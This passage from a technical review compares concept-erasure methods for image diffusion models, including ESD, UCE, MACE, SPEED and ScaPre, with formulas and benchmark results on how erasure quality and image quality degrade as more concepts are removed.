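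Erasing nudity did little to reduce other kinds of harm. On I2P's violence prompts, the inappropriate probability fell only from 0.43 to 0.37. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also trained ESD on SLD's whole 20-entry text as if it were one concept. This lowered the probability to 0.24 for violence and from 0.52 to 0.16 for shocking images, while sexual content stayed at about the same level as after the nudity edit. A single edit can thus cover several kinds of harm if one text describes them all, though the result was better than medium SLD in three of the seven categories and worse in the other four.

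### A longer description for SLD

A developer can extend SLD to more concepts by adding words to the text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, tested this by raising the number of concepts from 1 to 15, 25 and 40. The list began with the cartoon dog Snoopy and grew to include other characters, celebrities, painters and a few ordinary things. In their example images, SLD became gradually worse at suppressing the listed concepts as the list grew.

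They suggest two causes. SLD joins all the names into one text, and the text encoder may represent each name less distinctly as the text grows. The encoder also accepts only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words), so it may cut off the names at the end of a long list, which then have no effect.

The evidence for this decline is thin. Wang and colleagues show example images for the larger lists but no scores, and none of the 40 concepts is harmful. They do give scores for up to three concepts, but SLD erased so little with one concept that these scores could hardly show a decline. For prompts that mention Snoopy, CLIPScore should fall sharply if the dog disappears, but it was 28.51 for the unedited model and 27.84 with either one or three concepts on SLD's list.

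This seems at odds with SLD's good results on I2P, where its text has 20 entries. The difference may be that many of those entries overlap. "Violence", "brutality" and "cruelty", for example, all lead to similar pictures. Forty unrelated names have no common direction, so their average may not point clearly at any of them. If that is right, the number of words matters less than how different their meanings are.

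Wang and colleagues ran the test to support their own method, AdaVD, which gives every concept a separate direction. AdaVD works on the value vectors in the cross-attention layers, which determine what each word adds to the picture. For one concept with value vector v_t, it changes a prompt word's value v to

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{v_t \cdot v}{v_t \cdot v_t}\,v_t$$

The fraction measures how much of v points along v_t. The factor δ is close to zero when the two vectors are not very similar, which protects words that have little to do with the concept. To erase several concepts, AdaVD first computes a set of perpendicular directions that spans them all, so adding a concept doesn't weaken the erasure of the others.

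When erasing only Snoopy, AdaVD reduced CLIPScore to 20.28. It also changed other pictures much less than SLD did. The FID between dog images before and after the edit was 2.32 for AdaVD and 41.95 for SLD. In the example images, AdaVD still removed its targets when erasing 40 concepts, though small errors had appeared in the hands and mouth of a cartoon bear it should not have changed. Like SLD, AdaVD leaves the weights unchanged and acts only while the model runs.

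### Fourteen concepts for ESD

The original ESD paper contains early evidence that erasing several targets can distort related images. Gandikota and colleagues adapted the method to erase single works of art, such as "The Starry Night". Erasing one had little effect on other famous works, but those works became more distorted as more were erased. Pictures that weren't art changed little.

In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 14 concepts: nudity, the ten objects from the original ESD experiments, and the styles of Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso. Only nudity is a harmful concept. AlignGuard's developers tested SLD and ESD on far more concepts, 723 in total. Sun and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts and measured FID and CLIPScore on 10,000 everyday captions.

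| Model | Nudity detections | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 621 | 17.84 | 31.08 |
| ESD, nudity only | 357 | 17.06 | 30.54 |
| ESD, 14 together | 204 | 22.56 | 29.12 |
| ESD, 14 in sequence, nudity first | 0 | 198.93 | 17.28 |
| ESD, 14 in sequence, nudity last | 1 | 170.79 | 18.60 |

Even with one concept, ESD did much worse here than in 2023, reducing nudity detections by 43 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the original paper. The unedited model's count also differs, 621 against 796, so the two groups can't have measured nudity in the same way. Sun and colleagues also trained ESD as a LoRA adapter, but their version was better at removing objects, leaving them recognisable in 3.6 per cent of images instead of 12.6.

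The model from which ESD erased nudity and then 13 other concepts has the fewest nudity detections in the table because, as with the grey speckle in the earlier example, it can hardly draw anything recognisable. Its FID is 11 times that of the unedited model, and its CLIPScore on captions unrelated to nudity has dropped from 31.08 to 17.28. The other concepts show the same pattern, with the target objects recognised in 0 per cent of images and an FID above 180.

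ESD's loss helps explain the damage, since it covers only the model's response to the erased concept and has no term to protect others. A single edit does limited harm, but each further edit adds damage to weights that are already damaged. In the original experiments, erasing one object left recognition of the others at about 81 per cent of its previous level. If ten such losses multiplied, only about 12 per cent would remain. Real losses may not multiply this way, but the estimate shows how a series of individually tolerable edits can ruin a model.

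Erasing all 14 concepts together is less destructive. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower nudity count, 204 instead of 357, to damage rather than better erasure. Their finding that the images had become less varied supports this, but a CLIPScore of 29.12 means the model still follows prompts fairly well, so some of the reduction may come from erasure. The classifier recognised the erased objects in 18.1 per cent of images, up from 3.6 per cent when each object had its own model. Erasing all 14 concepts from one model therefore removed some of them less thoroughly and still made the model worse at everything else.

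A developer who uses ESD and wants to add a fifteenth concept would therefore have to retrain the original model on all fifteen. The sequential results come from one group presenting a competing method, but small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain such a large collapse.

### A separate adapter for each prompt

HyperErase, by Sun and colleagues, generates a LoRA adapter for each prompt instead of combining the edits. It produces the adapter from the user's prompt with a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. If the prompt includes a church, the adapter should erase churches, and if the prompt includes none of the 14 concepts, the adapter should change almost nothing.

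To train the hypernetwork, Sun and colleagues first ran ESD separately on each concept and saved 50 versions of each adapter during training. They paired these 700 adapters with prompts about the same concepts. A frozen language model turns the prompts into embeddings, from which the hypernetwork learns to predict the matching adapter as 7,502 small blocks of numbers. The main part of its loss is squared error.

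Because the size of the numbers caused difficulties, Sun and colleagues split every block into a pattern, which gives the direction of the change, and a scale, which gives its strength. The usual approach is to predict the logarithm of the scale, but then errors don't cancel out when the logarithm is converted back. If the prediction is too high by 0.5 half the time and too low by 0.5 the other half, the decoded scale is 1.65 or 0.61 times the correct one, which averages 1.13. A LoRA adapter is the product of two matrices, so the excess enters twice and makes the adapter too strong. Sun and colleagues predict the square root instead, which reduces the problem, and set the scale for each concept to the average scale of its 50 ESD adapters. They also stretch the predicted pattern back to full strength, because averaging over many examples shrinks it. Without this separate treatment of pattern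 and scale, there were 464 nudity detections instead of 359.

| HyperErase, 14 concepts | Nudity detections | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 359 | 16.96 | 30.57 |
| In sequence, nudity first | 666 | 17.64 | 30.96 |
| In sequence, nudity last | 332 | 17.03 | 30.57 |

Sun and colleagues trained HyperErase on all 14 concepts together, and it nearly matched separate ESD models. It had 359 nudity detections to ESD's 357, and the classifier recognised target objects in 3.9 per cent of images, compared with 3.6 per cent for ESD. HyperErase's nudity detections rose only slightly, from 348 with three concepts to 359 with 14. The method also worked on FLUX.1-dev, a newer image model.

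HyperErase copies its teacher, and with ESD as the teacher, 58 per cent of the original nudity detections remain. With a stronger teacher, the closed-form method RECE, the number of detections fell to 73 in the best run, but in several other runs the copying went wrong and the number reached 301.

HyperErase also failed when trained in sequence, but in the opposite way from ESD. When training began with nudity, the final model produced 666 nudity detections, more than the unedited model's 621. Target objects also reappeared in 69 per cent of images. Sun and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples overwrites what a network learned from earlier ones. They took no steps to prevent it, such as mixing old examples into the later training.

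The HyperErase paper nevertheless presents the method as suitable for adding concepts over time because image quality survives, which is a poor argument for a safeguard. A developer would notice at once that sequential ESD had ruined the pictures, whereas HyperErase keeps producing good pictures, with normal FID and CLIPScore, after it has stopped erasing earlier concepts. The developer would have to retest every earlier concept after each addition, or retrain on the full list. Retraining would at least be easier than with ESD, since the saved adapters for the old concepts can be reused.

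### Publishing the weights

A model edited with ESD has no separate safety component to delete, but prompts can be designed to get around the erasure. When Sun and colleagues tested ESD on nudity alone, such prompts produced 22 to 78 per cent as many detections of nudity as they did in the unedited model. This contradicts Gandikota and colleagues' claim that nobody could circumvent ESD, even with access to the weights.

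HyperErase lacks ESD's advantage for open release because it leaves the original model unedited and applies temporary adapters as it handles each prompt. A developer who released the system would have to publish the original model along with the hypernetwork, and a user could run the model alone. Merging an adapter into the weights beforehand doesn't solve this, because each adapter is meant for one prompt. A merged adapter for nudity would do roughly what ESD does for nudity and leave the other 13 concepts in place, and merging all 14 would bring back the interference that HyperErase was built to avoid. Sun and colleagues don't discuss open release, but their design suits a hosted service, where the company runs the hypernetwork and users never receive the weights.

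## Unified Concept Editing: rewriting weights by formula, up to about 100 artists

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates a model's new weights from a formula, so it needs no training, and an edit takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues introduced it in the same year as ESD. In their largest test, UCE erased about 100 artists' names before the model's other pictures became clearly worse. The often repeated limit of about 100 concepts comes from this test, which covered only artists. Other researchers have seen UCE damage a model when erasing far fewer concepts.

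### The formula

UCE edits the two matrices through which text enters each cross-attention layer, W_k for keys and W_v for values. The calculation is the same for both, so W stands for either one here. The developer writes a list E of concepts to erase and a list P of concepts to preserve, and the text encoder turns each name into an embedding c. Every concept on the erase list also gets a target v*, which is the output that the new matrix should produce for it. UCE then looks for the matrix W that minimises

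$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum measures how far the erased concepts are from their targets. The second measures how far the outputs for the preserved concepts have moved from those of the old matrix. This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a straight line to scattered points, and calculus solves it directly. At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero:

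$$\sum_{c_i \in E} (W c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^{T} + \sum_{c_j \in P} (W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j)\,c_j^{T} = 0$$

The rest is shorter in matrix form. Let the columns of C_E be the embeddings of the concepts to erase, the columns of V* their targets, and the columns of C_P the embeddings of the concepts to preserve. Moving everything that contains W to one side gives

$$W N = V^{*} C_E^{T} + W_{\text{old}}\, C_P C_P^{T}, \qquad N = C_E C_E^{T} + C_P C_P^{T}$$

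and multiplying by the inverse of N gives the answer:

$$W = \bigl(V^{*} C_E^{T} + W_{\text{old}}\, C_P C_P^{T}\bigr)\, N^{-1}$$

N has an inverse only if the listed embeddings together cover every direction in the embedding space, and a short list can't do that. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a preservation term for each coordinate axis. These terms keep the weight matrix near its old values in directions that no listed concept covers.

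TIME, an earlier method for changing a model's default assumptions, such as that roses are red, has only this general restraint, and an edit to one concept can spill over into similar ones. With UCE, a developer who erases one painter can list other painters to protect.

The target depends on the purpose of the edit. To erase an artist's style, UCE uses the old output for a neutral concept, such as "art". To erase nudity, it uses the old output for the empty prompt, so the word should add no more to the picture than an empty prompt would. The same formula can also make pictures of doctors more evenly male and female. In that case, the target is the output for "doctor" plus adjusted amounts of the male and female attributes. When a name consists of several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the last token of the replacement.

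### Objects and nudity

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the ESD test with ten kinds of object, erasing each from a separate model and leaving the preserve list empty. The classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6 per cent of images on average, compared with 12.6 per cent for ESD. Recognition of the other nine objects rose slightly, from 78.2 to 79.8 per cent, whereas ESD had lowered it. When they erased all ten objects from one model, the classifier recognised them in 4.0 per cent of images, and CLIPScore on everyday captions was 31.02, close to the unedited model's 31.32.

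*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports less even results for UCE on the same ten objects. UCE removed six of them completely, but golf balls still appeared in 56 per cent of images after being erased. Erasing the cassette player lowered recognition of the other nine objects by 20.8 points. The paper presents a competing method, and its test differs from the original, for example by treating cassette players and tape players as one category.

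UCE is weaker on nudity, reducing the number of images flagged for it on the I2P prompts by 49 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for ESD-u in the same test. Like ESD-x, UCE acts mainly when the prompt mentions the concept, but it changes unrelated images less than ESD-u does. On everyday captions, the LPIPS difference from the unedited model's images was 0.12 for UCE and 0.23 for ESD-u.

According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE can also be applied to any other image model whose cross-attention uses linear projections. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the embedding layers of FLUX, which reduced average recognition of the target objects from 90.6 to 23.9 per cent. Five of the ten objects disappeared completely, but gas pumps remained recognisable in 73 per cent of images and golf balls in 76 per cent.

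### From one artist to 1,000

For the scaling test, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased n of them from Stable Diffusion and put the remaining 1,000 − n on the preserve list. They then measured the effect on images generated from everyday COCO captions.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIPScore | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
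| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

There are no measurements between 100 and 500 erasures, so the breaking point could be anywhere in that range. LPIPS starts rising much earlier. With 100 artists erased, the same prompt and starting noise produce a noticeably different picture from the original model's, although it matches the prompt nearly as well.

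Everyday captions are also a lenient test, because they rarely involve painting. Gandikota and colleagues looked separately at artists on neither list. Pictures in these artists' styles changed little with up to 50 erasures and began to deteriorate beyond 100. At about 1,000, the model's pictures began to lose artistic nuance.

Protecting these unlisted artists required a long preserve list. In another test, the team erased only ten artists and varied how many others they preserved. The unlisted styles stayed nearly unchanged only when the preserve list had at least 500 names. The good result at 100 erasures therefore comes from an edit that explicitly protected 900 other artists.

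The limit was much lower in tests on celebrities. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used UCE to erase 10, 50 and 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erased people almost never appeared, but the edits severely damaged everything else. In the table, "other celebrities" are 100 people the edit was not meant to affect.

| Celebrities erased | Other celebrities recognised | CLIPScore on everyday captions |
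|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.7% | 26.53 |
| 10 | 71.2% | 24.07 |
| 50 | 31.9% | 13.45 |
| 100 | 20.9% | 13.49 |

The CLIPScores are on a lower scale than in the artist test, so they are best compared with the unedited model's score in the same table. By that comparison, UCE noticeably harmed the model with ten celebrities and had ruined it by 50. A shorter preserve list may explain part of the difference from the artist test. Li and colleagues were also promoting their own refinement of the formula, but small choices in the set-up probably don't explain such a large collapse.

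Erasing concepts one after another can damage the model, even with artists. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied UCE 100 times in a row, each time editing the weights left by the previous edit. After 100 artistic styles, CLIPScore on everyday captions had dropped from 26.52 to 13.97. After 100 celebrities it was 13.15, and the model could no longer draw any of the celebrities it was supposed to keep. ESD failed in a similar way after 14 edits. But UCE is fast enough that a developer who needs to erase another name can recalculate the edit for the full list from the original weights.

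### How overlapping concepts interfere

An edit that erases one concept can distort an unrelated one. Suppose, for example, that embeddings have only two numbers and the old matrix leaves every embedding unchanged. The developer wants to send e = (1, 0) to zero and keep p = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle between them. The closer cos θ is to 1, the more the two concepts overlap.

Leaving out the extra terms for the coordinate axes, least squares can meet both demands exactly. Sending e to zero makes the first column of the new matrix zero, and keeping p then determines the second column:

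$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \cos\theta/\sin\theta \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A third concept, at (0, 1), is on neither list and doesn't overlap with e. The new matrix sends it to (cos θ/sin θ, 1), which points in the same direction as p, so the network receives a stretched version of p when the prompt names the third concept. The output has a length of 1.15 instead of 1 if cos θ is 0.5, and 2.29 if cos θ is 0.9. The loss is zero in both cases because it counts only the two listed concepts.

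The extra terms reduce this distortion, but they also leave the erasure incomplete and change the preserved concept. With a weight of 0.1 on each axis and cos θ = 0.9, the third concept's output has a length of 1.40 instead of 2.29. However, the erased concept keeps 27.5 per cent of its old output, and the preserved concept, p, moves from (0.90, 0.44) to (0.68, 0.44).

The same thing happens in larger spaces. When UCE erases a single concept c, the change ΔW in the matrix affects any other embedding x as follows:

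$$\Delta W x = \frac{c^{T} N^{-1} x}{c^{T} N^{-1} c}\;\Delta W c$$

Every embedding therefore gets the same change as the erased concept, multiplied by a number that depends on how x and c relate to the listed concepts. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for concepts on the preserve list. If the number for one of these concepts is at least 0.3, its output moves at least 0.3 times as far as the erased concept's output. The formula finds the best compromise overall, but it can still change an individual concept too much.

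If an erased concept's embedding is at right angles to all the preserved ones, UCE leaves their outputs unchanged, so Li and colleagues' proposed proof that the error on preserved concepts can never be zero claims too much. Real embeddings are unlikely to meet this condition, though, and Li and colleagues did measure interference. When they used UCE to erase Snoopy, the FID between pictures of Pikachu before and after the edit was 19.06. It rose to 23.51 when they also erased Mickey Mouse, and to 29.20 when they erased SpongeBob as well.

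### What the number of dimensions explains

Text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so a matrix can produce any chosen outputs for up to 768 independent embeddings. With more than that, it usually can't match every output exactly. Preserved concepts never conflict with one another, because the old matrix already gives the right output for all of them. But an added erasure conflicts with them when their embeddings already span all 768 dimensions.

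The artist test has 1,000 names, so if the names are reasonably independent, the edit cannot meet all its targets exactly. This is true even when only one artist is erased, because the 999 preserved artists then determine the whole matrix. The formula implies that if each of the 1,000 artists were erased alone in turn, their outputs would move on average at most 768/1,000, or 77 per cent, of the way to the target.

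But the number of dimensions can't explain why the model works with 100 erasures and fails with 500, since the total is 1,000 in both cases. Subtracting the old matrix from UCE's solution shows what does change:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{c_i \in E} (v_i^* - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i)\,c_i^{T} N^{-1}$$

N contains the names from both lists, so it is the same in every row of the artist test. Moving an artist from the preserve list to the erase list adds one term to this sum without changing the others. The edit for 500 artists is therefore the sum of 500 separate changes, each as large as if that artist were the only one erased. The total would be about √5, or 2.2, times as large as for 100 artists if the changes pointed in random directions and partly cancelled out, and five times as large if they all pointed the same way. The changes probably align somewhat, because every artist has the same target,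 "art".

Wu and colleagues make a related argument about sequential edits. They attribute the accumulated disturbance to the replacement concept that all the edits share and to the overlap between the changes that different edits make. Their method reduces both, and it kept CLIPScore at 26.24 after erasing 100 celebrities.

Their measurements also show that this account is incomplete. By the end of the sequence, UCE had disturbed the value vectors for everyday captions slightly less than Wu and colleagues' method had, yet its pictures were far worse. The total size of the disturbance therefore doesn't determine picture quality. This may be because UCE also changes the keys, which this measurement leaves out.

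In the artist test, each artist added to the erase list came off the preserve list, so the results don't show whether the model could have kept its general abilities after 500 erasures if 900 other artists had still been protected. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a "critical mass" of artists to keep those abilities. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that 500 edits change the model more than 100 do.

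### From artists' names to harmful concepts

An artist's name is convenient to erase because people who want that artist's style usually put the name in the prompt, and the name has few other uses. Harmful pictures are less closely tied to particular words, as the modest result for nudity shows.

Each artist in the scaling test was one entry on the list, but a category as broad as violence would need many. If each such category needed 20 entries, a limit of 100 would allow only five. Gandikota and colleagues erased 20 sensitive concepts from one model, including hate, violence, suicide and drug use. They evaluated the result with a nudity detector, and UCE removed more nudity than ESD-u did with the same list. The test doesn't show whether pictures of violence or drug use became rarer.

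The entries on a list of harmful concepts would probably interfere with one another. *DyME* (2025) reports that the changes made to a model to erase similar concepts overlap more than those for dissimilar concepts. That study used LoRA adapters, but the UCE formula implies the same for overlapping embeddings. Different kinds of concepts can also interfere. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) tested MACE, a later method that builds on UCE, and found that erasing celebrities made the model worse at drawing objects. A list of harmful concepts would have both problems, since it contains many near-synonyms and mixes objects, acts and body parts.

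Deciding what to preserve is also harder for a concept like "blood" than for a painter. For a painter, the obvious choice is other painters, and researchers can collect hundreds of their names. The harmless neighbours of "blood" include surgery, blood donation and rare steak, and nobody has a complete list of them. Any neighbour the developer forgets is in the same position as the third concept in the two-dimensional example.

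UCE edits one name at a time, but whether a picture is harmful often depends on the whole scene. UCE can redirect the word "stabbing", but a prompt can describe the same act in ordinary words that no developer would want to erase. Because the text encoder mixes some of the surrounding sentence into each word's embedding, a listed word also has a somewhat different embedding in every prompt, while UCE calculates its edit from the embedding of the name alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a word's position in the prompt alters its embedding, so the formula's guarantees hold only approximately in use.

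These differences all suggest that the limit for harmful concepts is below 100, but not how far below. UCE collapsed on AlignGuard's 723 harmful concepts, which shows only that 723 is too many.

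## MACE, SPEED and ScaPre: attempts to erase hundreds of concepts

MACE, SPEED and ScaPre all build on UCE's idea of calculating new cross-attention matrices from a formula, and aim to erase long lists of concepts without ruining the model. In their main tests, MACE and SPEED each erased 100 celebrities at once, and ScaPre erased 50 kinds of object. All three did much better than UCE on the same lists, but the edited models became worse at drawing related things, and the tests on harmful content covered little besides nudity.

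### MACE: one adapter for each concept

UCE changes the model's response to a concept's name but not to the words around it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *MACE* that this can leave the concept in place, because the text encoder mixes information between words and other parts of the prompt carry traces of the name. When the team replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

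MACE therefore begins with the neighbouring words. To erase "airplane", the developer chooses a general replacement such as "sky". MACE then looks for a key matrix W′ that gives every other word in the prompt the key it would have had next to "sky":

$$\min_{W'} \sum_{i} \lVert W' e_i^{f} - W e_i^{g} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \lVert W' e_j^{p} - W e_j^{p} \rVert^2$$

Here e^f is the embedding of a word next to "airplane", e^g is the embedding of the same word next to "sky", and e^p is an embedding from everyday captions, whose key should stay the same. This is UCE's least-squares problem with different entries. MACE treats the value matrix in the same way. This step doesn't yet address the word "airplane" itself.

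The second step trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept. The original model draws eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks the area that the concept occupies in each one. The training program adds noise to the pictures and measures how much attention the marked areas pay to the concept's name:

$$L = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{l} \lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M \rVert^2$$

Here, A is the attention map of word i in layer l at step t, S is the set of words in the name, and the mask M is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it. Reducing this loss for 50 training steps teaches the network to ignore the name where it would otherwise draw the concept.

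MACE trains mostly on later denoising steps, when the picture has become one particular person. In earlier steps, a picture of Bill Clinton is a vague head that could still become Bill Murray, so training on those steps could affect everyone called Bill.

Finally, MACE merges the adapters. Simply averaging them makes them interfere with one another. MACE instead solves another least-squares problem to find the merged matrix that best reproduces each adapter's output for its own concept and the original output for everyday captions. Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without these components, then ran a celebrity detector on pictures of the erased people and of 100 others.

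| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| Neighbouring words only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| With adapters, averaged | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| With adapters, merged by formula | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Merged by formula, trained on later steps | 4.31% | 84.56% |

Averaging the 100 adapters equally erased the targets almost completely and damaged most other faces too. This is surprising because an equal average leaves each adapter with a hundredth of its strength, which should make the erasure weak. The adapters may all have had a similar effect on faces in general, which averaging would preserve.

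Lu and colleagues also tested lists of 1, 5 and 10 celebrities. They found the overall balance between erasing and preserving worsened noticeably from 10 to 100 celebrities, and they warn that this could prevent MACE from erasing thousands of concepts.

Lu and colleagues' test on 100 artists' styles helps to explain UCE's limit. UCE collapsed on everyday captions, with a CLIPScore of 19.17 and an FID of 77.72, while MACE scored 29.51 and 12.71. UCE had worked with 100 erasures in its original test, but 900 other artists were preserved there, and Lu and colleagues preserved only 100. The difference suggests that UCE's limit of about 100 depends heavily on the length of the preserve list. MACE's CLIPScore for prompts that named an erased artist fell from 29.63 to 22.59, while its score for the other artists barely changed, from 28.90 to 28.58.

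### SPEED: edits that leave the retain set alone

UCE weighs erasure against preservation, so a long erase list can outweigh the concepts that the developer wants to keep. SPEED, the method of Li and colleagues, makes preservation a strict condition. If the columns of C₀ are the embeddings of the retain set, the change Δ to the matrix must satisfy

$$\Delta C_0 = 0$$

Changes that meet this condition form the null space of the retain set. To find it, SPEED breaks C₀C₀ᵀ down into perpendicular directions and picks out those in which the retained embeddings have no component. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the edit. SPEED then chooses the change that minimises

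$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)\,C_1 - W C_* \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

where C₁ contains the concepts to erase and C_* their replacements. The last term keeps the edit small.

The two-dimensional example from the discussion of UCE shows the trade-off. The developer wanted to erase e = (1, 0) and keep p = (0.90, 0.44), and a third concept at (0, 1) was on neither list. With a weight of 0.1 on the size of the edit, UCE left 27.5 per cent of the erased concept's output and moved p to (0.68, 0.44). With the same weight, SPEED's strict condition keeps p unchanged but leaves 34.5 per cent of the erased concept's output. The condition protects only the concepts listed to be kept, so an unlisted concept can change more than it would under UCE. In this example, the length of the third concept's output grows from 1 to 1.68, compared with 1.40 under UCE.

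A larger retain set would protect more concepts but leave fewer directions for edits. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 768 independent retained concepts would leave none. The program then has to edit along directions in which the retained concepts have only small components, so it no longer protects them exactly.

Li and colleagues deal with this by choosing the retain set more carefully. SPEED first calculates an edit with no protection and measures how far it would move each concept in the set. It drops those that would move less than average, because protecting them uses up directions for little benefit. It then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts to protect nearby concepts as well. It also keeps the outputs unchanged for the marker that opens every prompt and for the empty prompt, since both affect every picture.

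These refinements reduced the edit's effect on other styles. When Van Gogh was erased with the basic null-space method, the FID between pictures in four other painters' styles before and after the edit averaged 50.43. Fixing the two constant outputs reduced it to 48.17, filtering the retain set to 38.02, and adding the altered copies to 29.35.

Li and colleagues then repeated the celebrity test with SPEED and MACE. The detector recognised the 100 other celebrities in 89.7 per cent of the unedited model's images.

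| Celebrities erased | MACE: erased recognised | MACE: others recognised | MACE: time | SPEED: erased recognised | SPEED: others recognised | SPEED: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 87.7% | 207 s | 1.8% | 89.1% | 3.8 s |
| 50 | 3.4% | 84.3% | 936 s | 3.5% | 88.5% | 4.2 s |
| 100 | 4.8% | 80.2% | 1,736 s | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5.0 s |

The figures for MACE are close to its developers' own. In both tests, erasing 100 celebrities reduced recognition of other celebrities to about 90 per cent of its previous level. With SPEED, it stayed at about 95 per cent. The small difference in erasure between the two methods, about five images in 500, could be chance. SPEED also did less damage on everyday captions, with a CLIPScore of 26.22 after 100 erasures, compared with 24.80 for MACE and 26.53 for the unedited model.

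MACE takes about half an hour to erase 100 names and SPEED takes five seconds, so a developer can easily recalculate the whole edit with SPEED, as with UCE, whenever the list grows.

### ScaPre: fifty kinds of object

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) turned to objects in *Forget Many, Forget Right*. Objects lack the convenient proper names of celebrities. Their method, ScaPre, extends the closed-form approach by penalizing directions that many erased concepts share and weighting each row of the matrix according to how closely it is tied to the erased concepts.

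The penalty starts from the word embeddings c of all the concepts on the erase list. Adding up the products ccᵀ gives a matrix S with large values in the directions where these embeddings overlap. ScaPre combines S with a constant and a second overlap term R:

$$A = \lambda I + S + R$$

To set the weights, ScaPre treats each row of the key or value matrix as a channel that is either active or inactive for a given input. It calculates the mutual information between the channel's activity and whether the input is about a concept or neutral, which measures how well one predicts the other. A channel that is active for 90 per cent of inputs about a concept and 10 per cent of neutral inputs has a mutual information of 0.37, while one that is active for half of each has zero. Each channel's weight α_i is its highest mutual information for any erased concept, divided by the highest value across all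 channels.

With these weights on the diagonal of a matrix B, the new matrix W solves

$$BW + WA = V^{*}C_E^{T}$$

where C_E contains the embeddings to erase and V* their targets. In coordinates that follow the main directions of A, each entry of the solution is the matching entry of the right-hand side divided by α_i + a_j, where a_j is the strength of A in direction j. If the right-hand entry is 1 and α_i is 0.2, the result is 1 for a direction with a_j = 0.8 and only 0.2 for one with a_j = 4.8. Shared directions therefore contribute less. A last step moves the result part of the way back towards the original matrix, so that the relations between its rows stay similar.

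But the printed equations can't be the whole method. Deng and colleagues write that the targets V* are often zero. When they are, the right-hand side is zero and the only solution is W = 0, which means prompts have no effect. The last step wouldn't fix this, because its formula turns a zero matrix into a zero matrix. The actual code presumably does something more, so the test results are a better guide to ScaPre than its formula.

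In the largest test, Deng and colleagues erased 50 object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including tigers, violins, pizzas and traffic lights. They compared ScaPre with several other methods, among them Sculpting Memory, an earlier method that erases multiple concepts by fine-tuning.

| Method | Erased objects recognised | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 87.7% | 31.43 | 13.92 |
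| UCE | 0.0% | 22.23 | 56.81 |
| MACE | 78.9% | 31.23 | 17.73 |
| ESD | 19.6% | 28.21 | 18.12 |
| Sculpting Memory | 22.5% | 28.83 | 14.94 |
| ScaPre | 3.9% | 29.41 | 17.18 |

ScaPre has the best combination of erasure and quality here, and the edit took about two minutes. Deng and colleagues also claim that it can erase up to five times more concepts than the best competing method while quality stays acceptable. They base this on curves of CLIPScore and FID as the list grows to 50 concepts, but they give no number for "acceptable", and the claim depends heavily on that threshold. If acceptable meant a CLIPScore of at least 29, Sculpting Memory would miss it at 50 concepts by only 0.17 points. If it meant an FID below 16, Sculpting Memory would pass and ScaPre would fail. Sculpting Memory erased much less, but these thresholds concern only quality. The comparison did not include SPEED, which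 is probably the strongest rival.

Deng and colleagues' tests of ScaPre's components show more clearly how much erasure damages other concepts. They measured how often a classifier still recognised objects that the edit should have preserved. The rate was 85.4 per cent after erasing 5 concepts, 83.2 per cent after 10, 76.3 per cent after 25 and 72.1 per cent after 50. It fell with each increase in the number of erased concepts, but did not collapse suddenly as with UCE.

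The team also tested objects that are easy to confuse. From each of five groups of similar things, such as dog breeds or balls, ScaPre had to erase two and keep three. Recognition of the erased objects fell from 83.9 to 5.8 per cent, and recognition of the kept objects fell from 86.6 to 76.3 per cent. With UCE, recognition of the kept objects fell to 5.6 per cent. ScaPre's results were uneven, though. After it had erased footballs and volleyballs, recognition of ping-pong balls dropped from 94.2 to 60.8 per cent, while rugby balls did better.

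The result for MACE is hard to believe. In a smaller test by Deng and colleagues, after MACE was used to erase ten objects, the classifier still recognised them in 78.5 per cent of images. Lu and colleagues had reported 8.5 per cent when erasing ten other objects one at a time, and another group measured 5.0 per cent when erasing ten objects together. Deng and colleagues say they used the official code with its recommended settings, but something in their set-up probably kept MACE from working properly.

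### Erasing related concepts as a group

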